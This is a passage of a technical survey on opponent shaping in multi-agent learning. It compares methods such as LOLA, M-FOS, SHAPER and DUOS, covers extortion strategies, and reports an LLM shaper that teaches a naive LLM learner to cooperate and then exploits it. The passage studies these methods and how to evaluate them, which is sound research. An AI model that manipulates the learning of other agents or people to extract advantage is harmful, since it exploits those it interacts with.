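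A weak point of LOQA's assumption is that its predictions depend on the scale of the payoffs. If cooperating is worth 1 point more than defecting, the formula predicts that the opponent will cooperate with a probability of 0.73. Multiplying every payoff by 3 raises the prediction to 0.95, although the game is strategically unchanged. Papers do differ this much, since Foerster and colleagues used payoffs three times as far apart as those Zhao and colleagues used for the same dilemma. An opponent that always takes its most valuable action, or one whose value estimates are badly out of date, will depart from the prediction in other ways.

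Aghajohari and colleagues also noticed that late in training, once their prisoner's dilemma agents cooperated in nearly every match, the agents had little experience of defection left to learn from and became less likely to retaliate. In the Coin Game, training an agent against stored earlier versions of itself made it harder for defectors to exploit. Model-free shapers learn how opponents respond from play alone, so their assumptions about opponents depend on which ones they train against.

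### Finding the broken assumption

The most useful record to keep during training is the learning step the shaper predicts for its opponent, alongside the step the opponent actually takes. If the opponent's parameters are hidden, its move frequencies before and after an update are enough. A steady gap between prediction and observation appears before its effect on the score is clear.

The gap alone may not show what caused it. On the tandem, either a frozen rider or a second shaper stays at s = 1.3125 while the first shaper waits for it to retreat. The first shaper can tell which it faces by deliberately pushing 0.1 harder than its rule specifies. A frozen rider stays where it is, while a second shaper eases off by about 0.013 at its next update.

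| Symptom | Assumption to suspect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The shaper predicts steps, but the opponent's policy stays the same even after a disturbance | The opponent learns | Retrain with the look-ahead rate at zero; a higher return means that shaping was costing reward |
| The opponent moves in the predicted direction, but too far or not far enough | The look-ahead rate is right | Rescale the rate by the observed ratio, then repeat the run at half and double that value |
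| The opponent moves in the opposite direction | The payoffs are right | Hold the shaper at several fixed policies and record where the opponent settles against each |
| Both players do worse than two naive learners would | The opponent doesn't shape back | Replace one of them with a naive learner and see whether the other's return rises |
| A simple table of probabilities learns to cooperate and a neural network doesn't | The form of the policy makes no difference | Give two networks different weights but the same behaviour, apply one update to each and compare the resulting policies |
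| Cooperation disappears when the shaper has to estimate the opponent's policy | The estimate is good enough | Test its predictions on recent matches left out of the fitting |
| Multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes the outcome | For LOLA, the step sizes suit the payoffs; for LOQA, the opponent's choices follow the exponential formula | For LOLA, divide the learning rates by the same number; for LOQA, compare the formula with the opponent's observed choices |
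| Cooperation stays high while retaliation fades | Training still includes enough defection | Play every saved version of the agent against always-defect |

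## Testing against opponents that learn without shaping

Most shapers are built to face naive learners, which usually learn to cooperate with them. The shaper's own cooperation is less certain, because a shaper trained only on its own reward has a reason to defect as often as it can while the opponent still learns to cooperate.

### Extortion by a fixed strategy

A player can do this without learning anything. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered memory-one strategies that, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs whatever the other player does. They are known as zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate ones fix the player's own gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a multiple, χ, of the opponent's gain:

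own payoff − 1 = χ × (opponent's payoff − 1)

The table gives one such strategy for χ = 3. The extortioner's own move comes first.

| Previous round | Payoffs | Probability of cooperating next | Change from its last move | (Own − 1) − 3 × (opponent's − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| CD | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

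The fourth column is the extortioner's probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a player's cooperation rate can't rise or fall forever. Each entry is 1/26 of the number in the last column, so the last column must average zero too. This means that the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, however the opponent plays.

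The opponent can only choose how large both gains are. If it always defects, both players get 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4, so the opponent averages 21/11 (1.91) and the extortioner averages 41/11 (3.73). Full cooperation is the opponent's best reply, although it earns much less than the 3 it would get with a fair partner. Two fixed extortioners of this kind get 1 each, because each player's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Extortioners that keep learning may move away from this outcome.

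Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner earns (13χ + 2)/(3χ + 2) and the opponent earns 3(χ + 4)/(3χ + 2). As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff rises toward 4.33 and the opponent's falls toward 1. No strategy can average more than 4.33 while its opponent averages at least 1, so a shaper that scores above 4.33 is holding its opponent below the payoff for mutual defection.

### Learning over many opponent updates

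LOLA anticipates only one step of its opponent's learning, which makes it hard to plan to teach the opponent over many updates and benefit later. Model-free shapers avoid this limit by learning from whole histories of an opponent's learning. They train in trials, each of which is a series of episodes against an opponent that starts untrained. In each episode, the two agents play a match, or a batch of matches, and the opponent then updates its policy. The shaper updates its own weights only when the trial ends, to raise its total reward over all the episodes. Accepting less reward in an early episode is therefore worthwhile if the opponent learns behaviour that earns the shaper more later. The shaper doesn't need the opponent's payoffs or any derivative of its learning rule.

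The main methods differ in what the shaper may change during a trial. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) keeps the shaper's memory-one policy fixed while the opponent makes 50 updates, and adjusts the policy between trials. One version of the method still differentiates through the opponent's learning. The other, which is model-free, tries random variations of the policy and moves towards those that earned more reward.

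*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which chooses a new policy for every episode. In the matrix games, a network receives both players' policies from the previous episode and outputs the shaper's next policy. Each trial lasts for 100 opponent updates. In the Coin Game, where policies are too large to handle this way, M-FOS receives only the record of play.

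Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, reduced this to a single recurrent network, SHAPER, whose memory lasts for the whole trial. They distinguish between *history*, which is what has happened in the current episode, and *context*, which is what happened in earlier episodes. Remembering history is enough to play tit-for-tat, while context shows how the opponent is changing.

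Context matters because an opponent that learns well enough will settle on its best reply to a fixed policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, that reply earns the opponent at least 1, since it could get that much by always defecting. A shaper with context can wait until the opponent has adapted to one policy and then switch to another.

The difference is clearest in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A learner can exploit any fixed policy in this game except a coin toss. When Khan and colleagues compared the two methods against a naive learner, the Good Shepherd scored 0.0 and SHAPER scored 0.9 out of a possible 1. They then cleared SHAPER's memory between episodes. Its score fell from 0.5 to 0 with episodes of two rounds, but it still scored 0.5 with episodes of 100 rounds, presumably because a long episode reveals enough about the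 opponent's current policy. The value of memory across episodes therefore depends on episode length, and a test that uses only long episodes may miss it.

### What the naive learner is left with

The table shows results for the prisoner's dilemma on Foerster and colleagues' payoff scale: 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. The last column divides the shaper's gain over mutual defection (−2) by the learner's, so an even split is 1. Lu and colleagues trained one version of M-FOS with a genetic algorithm and another with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

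| Shaper | Results from | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Lu and colleagues | −1.30 | −1.52 | 1.5 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | Lu and colleagues | −0.75 | −1.69 | 4.0 |
| M-FOS, PPO | Lu and colleagues | −0.51 | −2.14 | Learner loses |
| Good Shepherd | Khan and colleagues | −1.0 | −1.3 | 1.4 |
| M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | −0.6 | −2.3 | Learner loses |
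| SHAPER | Khan and colleagues | −0.1 | −2.8 | Learner loses |

Every shaper in the table scores higher than its opponent, and every pair's combined score is higher than the −4 they would get from mutual defection. But in half of the pairs, the naive learner would have done better by always defecting. SHAPER's scores are consistent with the learner cooperating in almost every round and SHAPER defecting in about nine out of ten.

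Of the model-free shapers, the Good Shepherd, which has a fixed policy, exploits the learner least, and the two that adapt during the trial exploit it most. This fits the argument about stationary targets, although the methods also differ in architecture and optimiser, and the optimiser alone can change the result. M-FOS left the learner better off than mutual defection would when trained with a genetic algorithm, but worse off when trained with PPO. In their own experiments, Balaguer and colleagues compared the Good Shepherd's return with those of LOLA, tit-for-tat and several other strategies in twelve symmetric two-player games. It matched the best alternative in eleven games and beat it only in the prisoner's dilemma.

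Lu and colleagues looked at how M-FOS pushes a learner below −2. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between a policy like extortion and outright defection. The learner's gradient steps are too small to reach the best reply before M-FOS changes policy again, so the learner keeps swinging back and forth.

To check this explanation, they replaced the naive learner with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before playing, so M-FOS can't exploit a delay in its learning. M-FOS scored −0.71 against this opponent, and the two players' payoffs fell close to the straight line that defines extortion. Given the game's payoffs, the most the opponent could have scored was −1.58. Learning faster kept the opponent from doing worse than under mutual defection, but M-FOS still gained at least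 three times as much as its opponent did relative to that outcome.

Results from the Coin Game are harder to interpret. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner that scored −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Lu and colleagues show that the learner came to pick up more coins of its own colour, which is evidence of shaping. But Khan and colleagues found that in this game a trained agent can reach every coin before a beginner does, which leaves the beginner nothing to learn from. They recommend checking first that a new learner can learn at all against a competent agent that isn't a shaper. Showing each agent the grid with itself at the centre fixed the problem in their experiments. They also found that the Good Shepherd did about as well as SHAPER in the Coin Game, because the position of agents and coins often reveals who has just defected, so we can learn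 little about memory from a good score there.

### When the opponent stops learning

A real opponent may stop updating at any time, for instance when its owner finishes training it and deploys it. Khan and colleagues simulated this in the prisoner's dilemma by letting the naive learner update for two episodes and then freezing it. Neither SHAPER nor the Good Shepherd had met such an opponent in training. (The replay of DUOS's frozen policy was the reverse case, in which the shaper stopped adapting and the opponent went on learning.)

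Once the opponent is frozen, it can no longer learn, so the shaper does best to defect for the rest of the trial, whether the opponent mostly defects or cooperates regardless. SHAPER switched to defecting and averaged −0.8, while the opponent averaged −2.0. With its memory cleared between episodes, SHAPER averaged only −1.25 and the opponent −1.75. The Good Shepherd can't change its policy during a trial, so it kept using its shaping policy on the frozen opponent.

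SHAPER adapted well, recognising a situation it had never seen, but the result is evidence against cooperation surviving the change. The better-adapted version took more from its opponent, and any cooperation meant to teach the opponent no longer served a purpose once the opponent stopped learning. An evaluator running this test should record the shaper's cooperation rate before and after the freeze, separately for frozen opponents that retaliate and those that don't.

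### Language models as shapers and learners

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (first released in 2025, published at ICLR in 2026) applies the same design to language models. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, trained further with PPO. In each round, the model outputs one token representing its move. The naive learner's prompt contains the rules and the previous round's moves, and the learner updates after every 20-round game. The prompt for the shaper, called ShapeLLM, also includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial, which serves as context. ShapeLLM updates after five games.

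The table shows how each trained pair then played, averaged over five training runs with a shaper. The first column of scores is the average for two naive learners trained together.

| Game | Payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 each, 1 each, 0 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 1 and −1 | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
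| Chicken | 2 each for swerving; 3 and 1 if one swerves; −5 each if neither does | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each for stag, 1 each for hare; 3 for hare and 0 for stag if they differ | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | As in the first row, but the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the first row, a player can average at most 3.67 if its opponent gets at least 1, so no extortion strategy could reach the shaper's 3.96. DUOS also averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, but that result is less extreme because it was on Axelrod's scale, where the maximum is 5. The shaper's result barely changed when the trained pairs played games of 50 or 100 rounds.

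Extra information alone doesn't explain the advantage. When one of two naive learners also received the outcome counts for the current game, both still ended at 1.00. Unlike a shaper, however, the better-informed learner lost its counts after every game and was trained to maximise the reward of one game instead of five. The experiment can't show which of these two differences accounts for shaping.

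The models' initial behavior also affects the outcome. In one variation, the prompt listed the two actions in reverse order, and both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds. In some runs they kept cooperating, but only because neither model explored enough to discover that defecting could score higher. Shaping worked once the training included a bonus for trying both actions, and the shaper then scored 3.99 and its opponent 0.02. Cooperation between two language models after training is therefore hard to interpret without checking that both have tried the alternative.

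*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also tests different opponents. The same model starts out more or less cooperative depending on which letters stand for the actions, so a search through pairs of letters produced opponents with initial cooperation rates of roughly 75%, 50% and 25%. A new shaper was trained for each opponent. The shapers scored 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98, and the opponents scored 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. The training settings also differed, with the limit on how far one update could move the shaper's policy set at 0.2 for the most cooperative opponent and 0.0001 for the least. The experiment therefore shows that the training procedure can be made to work for each of these opponents, but not that a trained shaper could do equally well against a new one.

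The three opponents also shared the weakness of being unlikely to retaliate. After cooperating and being defected on, they initially cooperated again with a probability between 0.75 and 0.89. A more informative test would train one shaper against the first opponent, then freeze the shaper and have it play fresh copies of the other two while they learn.

### What keeps an exploited learner cooperating

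A player that always defects gets at least 1, the reward for mutual defection, whatever the shaper does. Yet these learners, which maximise their own reward, get 0.10 and don't switch to always defecting.

Part of the reason is that a learner changes slowly once it makes the same choice almost every time. Suppose it cooperates with probability c regardless of past moves, and its opponent always defects. With Axelrod's payoffs it earns 1 − c, so lowering c always helps. Learners usually adjust c through a parameter θ, with c = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the gradient with respect to θ is −c(1 − c). That is −0.25 when c is 0.5 but only about −0.01 when c is 0.99. With a step size of 1, the learner needs about 14 updates to get from 0.9 down to 0.5, and about 110 from 0.99. A shaper that has taught its opponent to cooperate almost every time can therefore defect for many updates before that cooperation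 falls substantially.

Sampling makes this worse, because the learner above would defect only once in 100 rounds, and ShapeLLM's opponent plays only 100 rounds between updates. That opponent also had a reduced learning rate and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Both choices stabilise training, and both probably help to keep the opponent's policy from changing much.

Timing also matters. During training, ShapeLLM's cooperation fell sharply, held steady while the opponent kept cooperating, then declined slowly to almost nothing. The scores were measured at the end of that decline, so they don't show whether the opponent would have stayed at 0.10 or was returning to defection. M-FOS similarly maximises its reward over 100 opponent updates, and its objective doesn't include what the opponent does after the last one.

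One test is to keep the shaper's weights fixed and let the opponent go on learning until both payoffs settle. Khan and colleagues did this in the Coin Game for 5,000 episodes. SHAPER still averaged 5.21 per episode and the learner −4.84, so the learner did not escape exploitation. This is worrying for the Coin Game, but it gives little evidence about whether a learner at 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma would stay there, because defecting protects a player much less in the Coin Game. A shaper in that game can keep hurting the learner by taking its coins, whatever colour the learner collects.

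An exploited learner in the prisoner's dilemma will probably escape if it takes larger steps, keeps trying both actions at some minimum rate, or makes more updates than the shaper's training allowed for. A no-regret learner, which in the long run earns at least as much as its best single action would have, can't be held to a payoff below 1 indefinitely. Tests should therefore vary the opponent's learning rate, exploration and number of updates, and should report its payoff over time as well as on average. If the payoff dips below 1 and recovers, the shaper was exploiting the opponent's slow learning. If it settles between 1 and 3, the shaper has found something closer to extortion, and the learner has no incentive to change how it plays.

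In Chicken, the exploited player is already doing the best it can. The opponent that earned 1.01 against ShapeLLM would get −5 if it refused to swerve, so faster learning or more exploration wouldn't help it.

### Opponents that refuse unfair terms

People often refuse extortion, even when accepting it would earn them 1.91 instead of 1. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate strategies outscored every human opponent they faced but earned less than the generous ones. People punished extortion by withholding full cooperation, which cost them money and cost the extortioner more.

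This punishment hurts the opponent less than the extortioner, because on the enforced payoff line with χ = 3, the extortioner loses three points for every point the opponent gives up. If the opponent cooperates at random in two rounds out of three instead of always, its payoff falls from 1.91 to 1.67, and the extortioner's falls from 3.73 to exactly 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the opponent cooperates any less often, the extortioner earns less than it would by playing fairly.

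An opponent's reward can determine how much unfairness it accepts. Suppose the reward is the opponent's own payoff minus β times the gap between the extortioner's payoff and its own. Along the extortion line, the gap is (χ − 1) times the opponent's gain over mutual defection, so the opponent prefers mutual defection whenever χ exceeds 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, it accepts χ up to 2, where the extortioner gets 3.5 and the opponent gets 2.25. With β = 2, the limit is 1.5, and the payoffs are about 3.31 and 2.54. Such an opponent limits extortion but doesn't eliminate it, and a shaper that could discover β would have a reason to demand just under the limit.

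Whether people refuse extortion also depends on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking, with extortion earning more than generosity, when people played for long enough and knew that their opponent was a computer. Under those conditions, over half of the extortionate strategies earned more than mutual cooperation would have. Power also matters. In an experiment where partners could be replaced, *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found that players in the stronger position earned 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 if they weren't, while the partners of extortioners got 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people try extortion on one another. It worked only in settings where extortion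 was part of a Nash equilibrium, and cooperation broke down in the others.

The learners in the shaping experiments can't refuse in this sense, because they maximize only their own reward and don't account for how a refusal would change the shaper. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that M-FOS's artificial opponents showed no sign of disciplining it, except possibly other M-FOS agents. If the results are meant to apply to human partners, the panel should include at least one opponent with a penalty for unequal payoffs, set at several values of β. A shaper trained on naive learners may well demand too much from such an opponent and end up with less than a tit-for-tat player would.

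### When shaping a naive learner helps both players

In Stag Hunt, each player can hunt stag, which pays only if the other does the same, or settle for a hare. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, but when one player was a shaper, both hunted stag. The shaper's task was to get the learner to this better equilibrium. Once there, neither player could gain by switching, because a shared stag pays 4 and hunting hare alone pays 3.

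The prisoner's dilemma always contains a temptation to defect on a cooperator, which Stag Hunt lacks. The payoff from doing so, T, is by definition greater than the payoff from mutual cooperation, R, so changing the numbers within the dilemma can shrink the temptation but never remove it. Changing what the shaper values can remove it. If the shaper adds w times the opponent's payoff to its own, it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator when w exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), where S is the payoff from cooperating with a defector. That threshold is 2/3 for Axelrod's payoffs, 1/2 for those of Foerster and colleagues and 1/3 for ShapeLLM's.

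A shaper with such values must also be willing to retaliate, or the learner will learn to exploit it. Defecting against a defector benefits the shaper immediately only if w is below (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3 on the same three scales. No value of w meets both conditions on any of these scales, so a shaper that cares enough about its opponent to cooperate will retaliate only to influence what the opponent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* mentions this difficulty, reporting that rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. M-FOS seems to have overcome it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS reached full mutual cooperation with every opponent tested when it maximised the average reward of both players. This is probably because the shaper has a long horizon, since retaliation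 that lowers the pair's total payoff now can raise it over 100 updates.

The cooperative prisoner's dilemma avoids the problem differently, by raising only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. Exploiting a cooperator still earns the shaper 4, which is now less than cooperating would, and against a defector, defecting still gives it 1 while cooperating gives 0. The shaper is effectively playing Stag Hunt while its opponent faces the original dilemma. The learner's score of 2.86 shows that a shaper can get a self-interested opponent to cooperate and then cooperate in return, but only after the experimenters changed the shaper's rewards to favor mutual cooperation.

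Khan and colleagues found one setting where no such change was needed. In their gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold decides how they play when they meet. SHAPER earned 22.44 per episode and the naive learner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. SHAPER did this partly by picking up most of the "defect" coins early in the trial, so that the learner got used to being rewarded for cooperative play. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned about 16 each, while the learner earned about 24. Neither agent can earn anything from a meeting until both have collected a coin, so a shaper earns little from a learner that has stopped collecting coins or never learned to. This plausibly explains the even split between SHAPER and the learner, though Khan and colleagues didn't test it separately.

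The Good Shepherd's best evidence with human players comes from a game in which the shaper had no selfish interest. Four participants put money into a common pool, the pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the shaper decided how to divide it. Balaguer and colleagues rewarded the shaper according to the participants' average welfare and trained it on simulated learners. In experiments with 236 groups of people, it produced higher welfare than equal, proportional or random division, although the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses because participants had dropped out.

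## Testing against other shapers, in pairs and in groups

A naive learner adapts to a shaper but doesn't try to shape it in return. Another shaper does, so each player may hold out for terms that the other has learned to refuse. An agent's success with naive learners is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with other shapers.

### Running a cross-play tournament

A cross-play tournament pairs every method with every other for the same number of matches and records both payoffs in a grid with one row and one column for each method. Each method is first trained several times from different random seeds. Agents that learn during deployment keep learning during the matches, and agents with a memory keep it for as long as their designers intended.

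Where a method meets itself, the grid needs two entries, one for exact copies and one for agents from different training runs. If only the exact copies cooperate, each run has probably settled on its own convention. For two different methods a and b, the cost of mixing them is

L(a, b) = U(a, a) + U(b, b) − U(a, b) − U(b, a)

The mixing cost is the total that two methods earn with their own kind minus the total they earn with each other. A value near zero doesn't always mean that the methods cooperate, because two methods that always defect have no mixing cost. The organiser should therefore also compare each pair's total with what two naive learners earn.

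Most tournaments include a naive learner, and an agent can get a high average score by exploiting it. Averaging the agent's scores against only the other shapers shows whether it did. The organiser also has to check that the rival methods work as reported, since a faulty reimplementation makes an easy opponent. Lee and colleagues wrote down nearly all their checks and pass thresholds before running them, which makes it harder to excuse a faulty reimplementation afterwards.

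### What the early tests found

Foerster and colleagues asked whether an agent could beat LOLA by looking one step further ahead. A second-order LOLA agent predicts that its opponent will take a LOLA step instead of a naive one. The table gives the row player's payoff per round, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Learning rule | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
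|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

A more accurate model of the other player does not guarantee a better result. Against a LOLA opponent, second-order LOLA correctly assumes that the opponent uses LOLA, while LOLA wrongly assumes that it is naive. Yet the second-order agent earned 0.13 less than a LOLA agent would have in its place, and its opponent earned 0.10 less.

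Of these three rules, LOLA earns the most against both a naive learner and another LOLA agent, so a player whose partner uses LOLA has no reason to switch. The result for two second-order agents is missing, so we can't tell whether LOLA is the only stable choice. If two second-order agents earned more than −1.14 each, neither would gain by going back to LOLA, and the second-order rule would be stable too. The agents also knew each other's exact parameters and payoffs, which strangers wouldn't know.

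M-FOS's performance depends heavily on its training partner. When Lee and colleagues trained it only against naive learners and then paired it with a copy of itself, the pair did slightly worse in the prisoner's dilemma than two naive learners. On a scale where 0 is the worst self-play score in the tournament and 1 is the best, M-FOS scored 0.005 and the naive learners scored 0.031.

M-FOS uses a curriculum for self-play in which two separately initialised agents, each maximising its own reward, start by training against naive learners and face each other more and more often. In Lee and colleagues' version, the chance of facing naive learners fell from 1 to 0 over the first 667 of 1,024 updates. The two agents then earned 2.99 a round out of a possible 3 and cooperated almost fully from their first match.

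That score comes from two agents that trained together, so it can't show whether either would cooperate with an M-FOS agent from another run. The curriculum was also less reliable in the Coin Game. When Lee and colleagues used the original code, only one run in three reached the pass mark.

Khan and colleagues paired different methods against each other in the gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet. All three methods had trained only against naive learners. Their weights stayed fixed during the test, although SHAPER and M-FOS could still adapt through memory. The table gives the row player's reward per episode.

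| Agent | With SHAPER | With the Good Shepherd | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

SHAPER and M-FOS each earn about 16 when paired with their own kind. Paired with each other, they earn only 12.40 between them, a drop of 20.33 in their combined score. Two naive learners earn 11.12 between them in this game, so nearly all the benefit of shaping is lost. M-FOS earns slightly less than a naive learner does with a naive partner.

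The Good Shepherd, by contrast, scores zero with its own copy but does well with SHAPER, and that pair's total of 48.84 is higher than either method reached with a naive learner. Agents in this game score only when they meet while holding coins, so a score of exactly zero probably means that the two copies never completed a meeting. If so, they failed to play the game properly, which an evaluator could mistake for defection. Khan and colleagues take the table as evidence that SHAPER is the more robust method. It is the best unfamiliar partner for both of the others, but its result with M-FOS shows that it is not robust with every partner.

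### How DUOS learns its update rule

Lee and colleagues built a much larger tournament around DUOS. DUOS's learning rule is a neural network called the meta-network, which is fixed after training. The meta-network revises the policy of a smaller network, and this policy starts each lifetime at random.

After each match, the meta-network receives a short summary for the opening round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each summary gives how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, DUOS's probability of cooperating and its average reward. The meta-network also has a memory of earlier matches and a copy of DUOS's payoff table.

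For each situation, DUOS outputs a number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the log-odds of cooperating, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of cooperating. If p is 0.5, one update can raise it to at most 0.73, and five updates can raise it to 0.993. DUOS therefore needs several matches to reach a nearly deterministic policy, and its opponent can respond to each change.

Lee and colleagues trained the meta-network on lifetimes of 100 matches. They averaged the reward over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, then took the mean of those four averages. Early matches count towards all four, so a point that DUOS earns with any of its first eleven policies weighs 16 times as much as a point it earns with any of its last fifty. This weighting favours rules that adapt quickly.

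To improve the rule, training adds random noise to the policy changes and plays four lifetimes from the same starting policies. If the policies that follow a noisy change earn more than the average of the other three lifetimes, training makes similar changes more likely. Unlike LOLA, this method doesn't need to differentiate through the opponent's learning, but training requires many lifetimes with opponents whose policies the experimenters can see.

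In the initial stage, DUOS spent 40% of its training with its own copy, 40% with naive learners and 10% each with agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. When it played its copy, both players received credit for the average of their two payoffs. Because the game is symmetric, this rewards the rule that would earn the most if both players used it. DUOS's cooperation with copies therefore came from training aimed directly at it, rather than from selfish play against naive learners.

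In each of six further rounds, a new exploiter trained against the current rule and could see DUOS's policy before every match. DUOS then trained against a mixture of 30% copies, 25% naive learners, 30% exploiters and 15% fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

### Scores in the prisoner's dilemma

DUOS faced eight opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocator shapes others by adding a reward for reciprocity to its own payoff. COALA-PG, like SHAPER, learns to choose actions based on its whole history of play. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are versions of LOLA and POLA that estimate the opponent's policy from its moves. The table lists the information each entrant has about its opponent and the average payoff it earned per round. The last column leaves out matches against the naive learner and is calculated from the published pairwise scores.

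| Entrant | Information about the opponent | Average, all opponents | Average, shapers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Its moves | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| LOLA-OM | Its moves and payoffs | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | Its moves | 1.94 | 1.72 |
| M-FOS | Its full policy | 1.91 | 1.63 |
| POLA-OM | Its moves and payoffs | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| M-FOS, history-based | Its moves in the last match | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| Reciprocator | Its full policy and payoffs, plus practice matches | 1.64 | 1.72 |
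| Naive learner | Its full policy | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| COALA-PG | Its moves | 1.54 | 1.47 |

DUOS still ranks first when the naive learner is excluded, but its lead over LOLA-OM falls from 0.22 to 0.10. M-FOS, which earned 3.88 against the naive learner, averages only 1.63 against other shapers. The naive learner earns about the same against shapers, so shaping gave M-FOS little advantage against them.

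Across all pairings of different shapers, the average payoff is 1.67. Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3, so these pairs obtained about a third of the possible gain over mutual defection. M-FOS and its history-based variant did worst, earning a combined 2.09 when mutual defection would have given them 2. These averages cover whole lifetimes, including early matches in which some agents were still learning, so they understate any cooperation that developed late.

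The three pairs with the highest joint payoffs all include LOLA-OM. Out of a possible 6, the joint payoff was 5.50 with the naive learner, 5.34 with DUOS and 5.19 with Reciprocator. The payoffs were split fairly evenly, with DUOS earning 2.58 to LOLA-OM's 2.76, for example. LOLA-OM did much worse with the shapers that had trained only on naive learners, earning 1.53 with M-FOS and 1.77 with SHAPER. The results of a learning rule can therefore depend on its opponent, which a single average hides.

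DUOS exploits naive learners, but when it plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and 99.8% by the end. DUOS receives no label identifying its opponent, so it has to react to how the other player behaves.

DUOS's cooperation carries over only in part to unfamiliar shapers. DUOS and SHAPER earned 4.06 between them, DUOS and M-FOS 3.73, and DUOS and POLA-OM 2.76. POLA-OM also did badly with its own copy, so its result with DUOS doesn't show that DUOS disrupted an otherwise cooperative partner. When POLA succeeded in earlier work, it used 400,000 matches to fit a model of the opponent before each set of updates. It had at most 50 matches in a tournament lifetime, which may explain much of the difference.

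DUOS also earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It still ranked first because the ranking counts the points an agent earns, so an agent that loses 2.58 to 2.76 ranks above one that wins 1.5 to 1. An agent that judged itself by its lead over its opponent would have a reason to prefer the second result, even though both players earn less.

### When neither side yields

Two shapers that each succeed against naive learners can both do badly when they meet, and the clearest example is the game of Chicken. In Lee and colleagues' version, two players who swerve earn 3 points each. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. If both go straight, they crash and earn 0. A shaper that keeps going straight can teach a naive learner to swerve, because the learner then earns 1 point instead of 0. M-FOS earned 3.91 points a round this way and SHAPER earned 3.92, while the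 naive learner earned 0.98 against each.

When M-FOS and SHAPER played each other, M-FOS earned 0.06 and SHAPER earned 0.26. Each held out for the other to give way, which would have worked against an opponent that gave way.

A short calculation shows why training on naive learners encourages this. Suppose a share q of possible partners always go straight and the rest always swerve. An agent that always goes straight earns 4(1 − q) on average, and one that always swerves earns 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q. Going straight earns more whenever q is below one half. An agent that trains only with partners who eventually yield is in effect training at q = 0, where refusing to yield looks like the best policy. At q = 1/2, both policies earn 2, whereas everyone would earn 3 if all swerved.

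This policy did poorly in the tournament because only two of M-FOS's six opponents, the naive learner and Reciprocator, gave way to it. An agent that always went straight would average 4 × 2/6, or 1.33, against these opponents, and M-FOS averaged 1.34. M-FOS came last, while Reciprocator came first with 1.56 and the naive learner second with 1.53.

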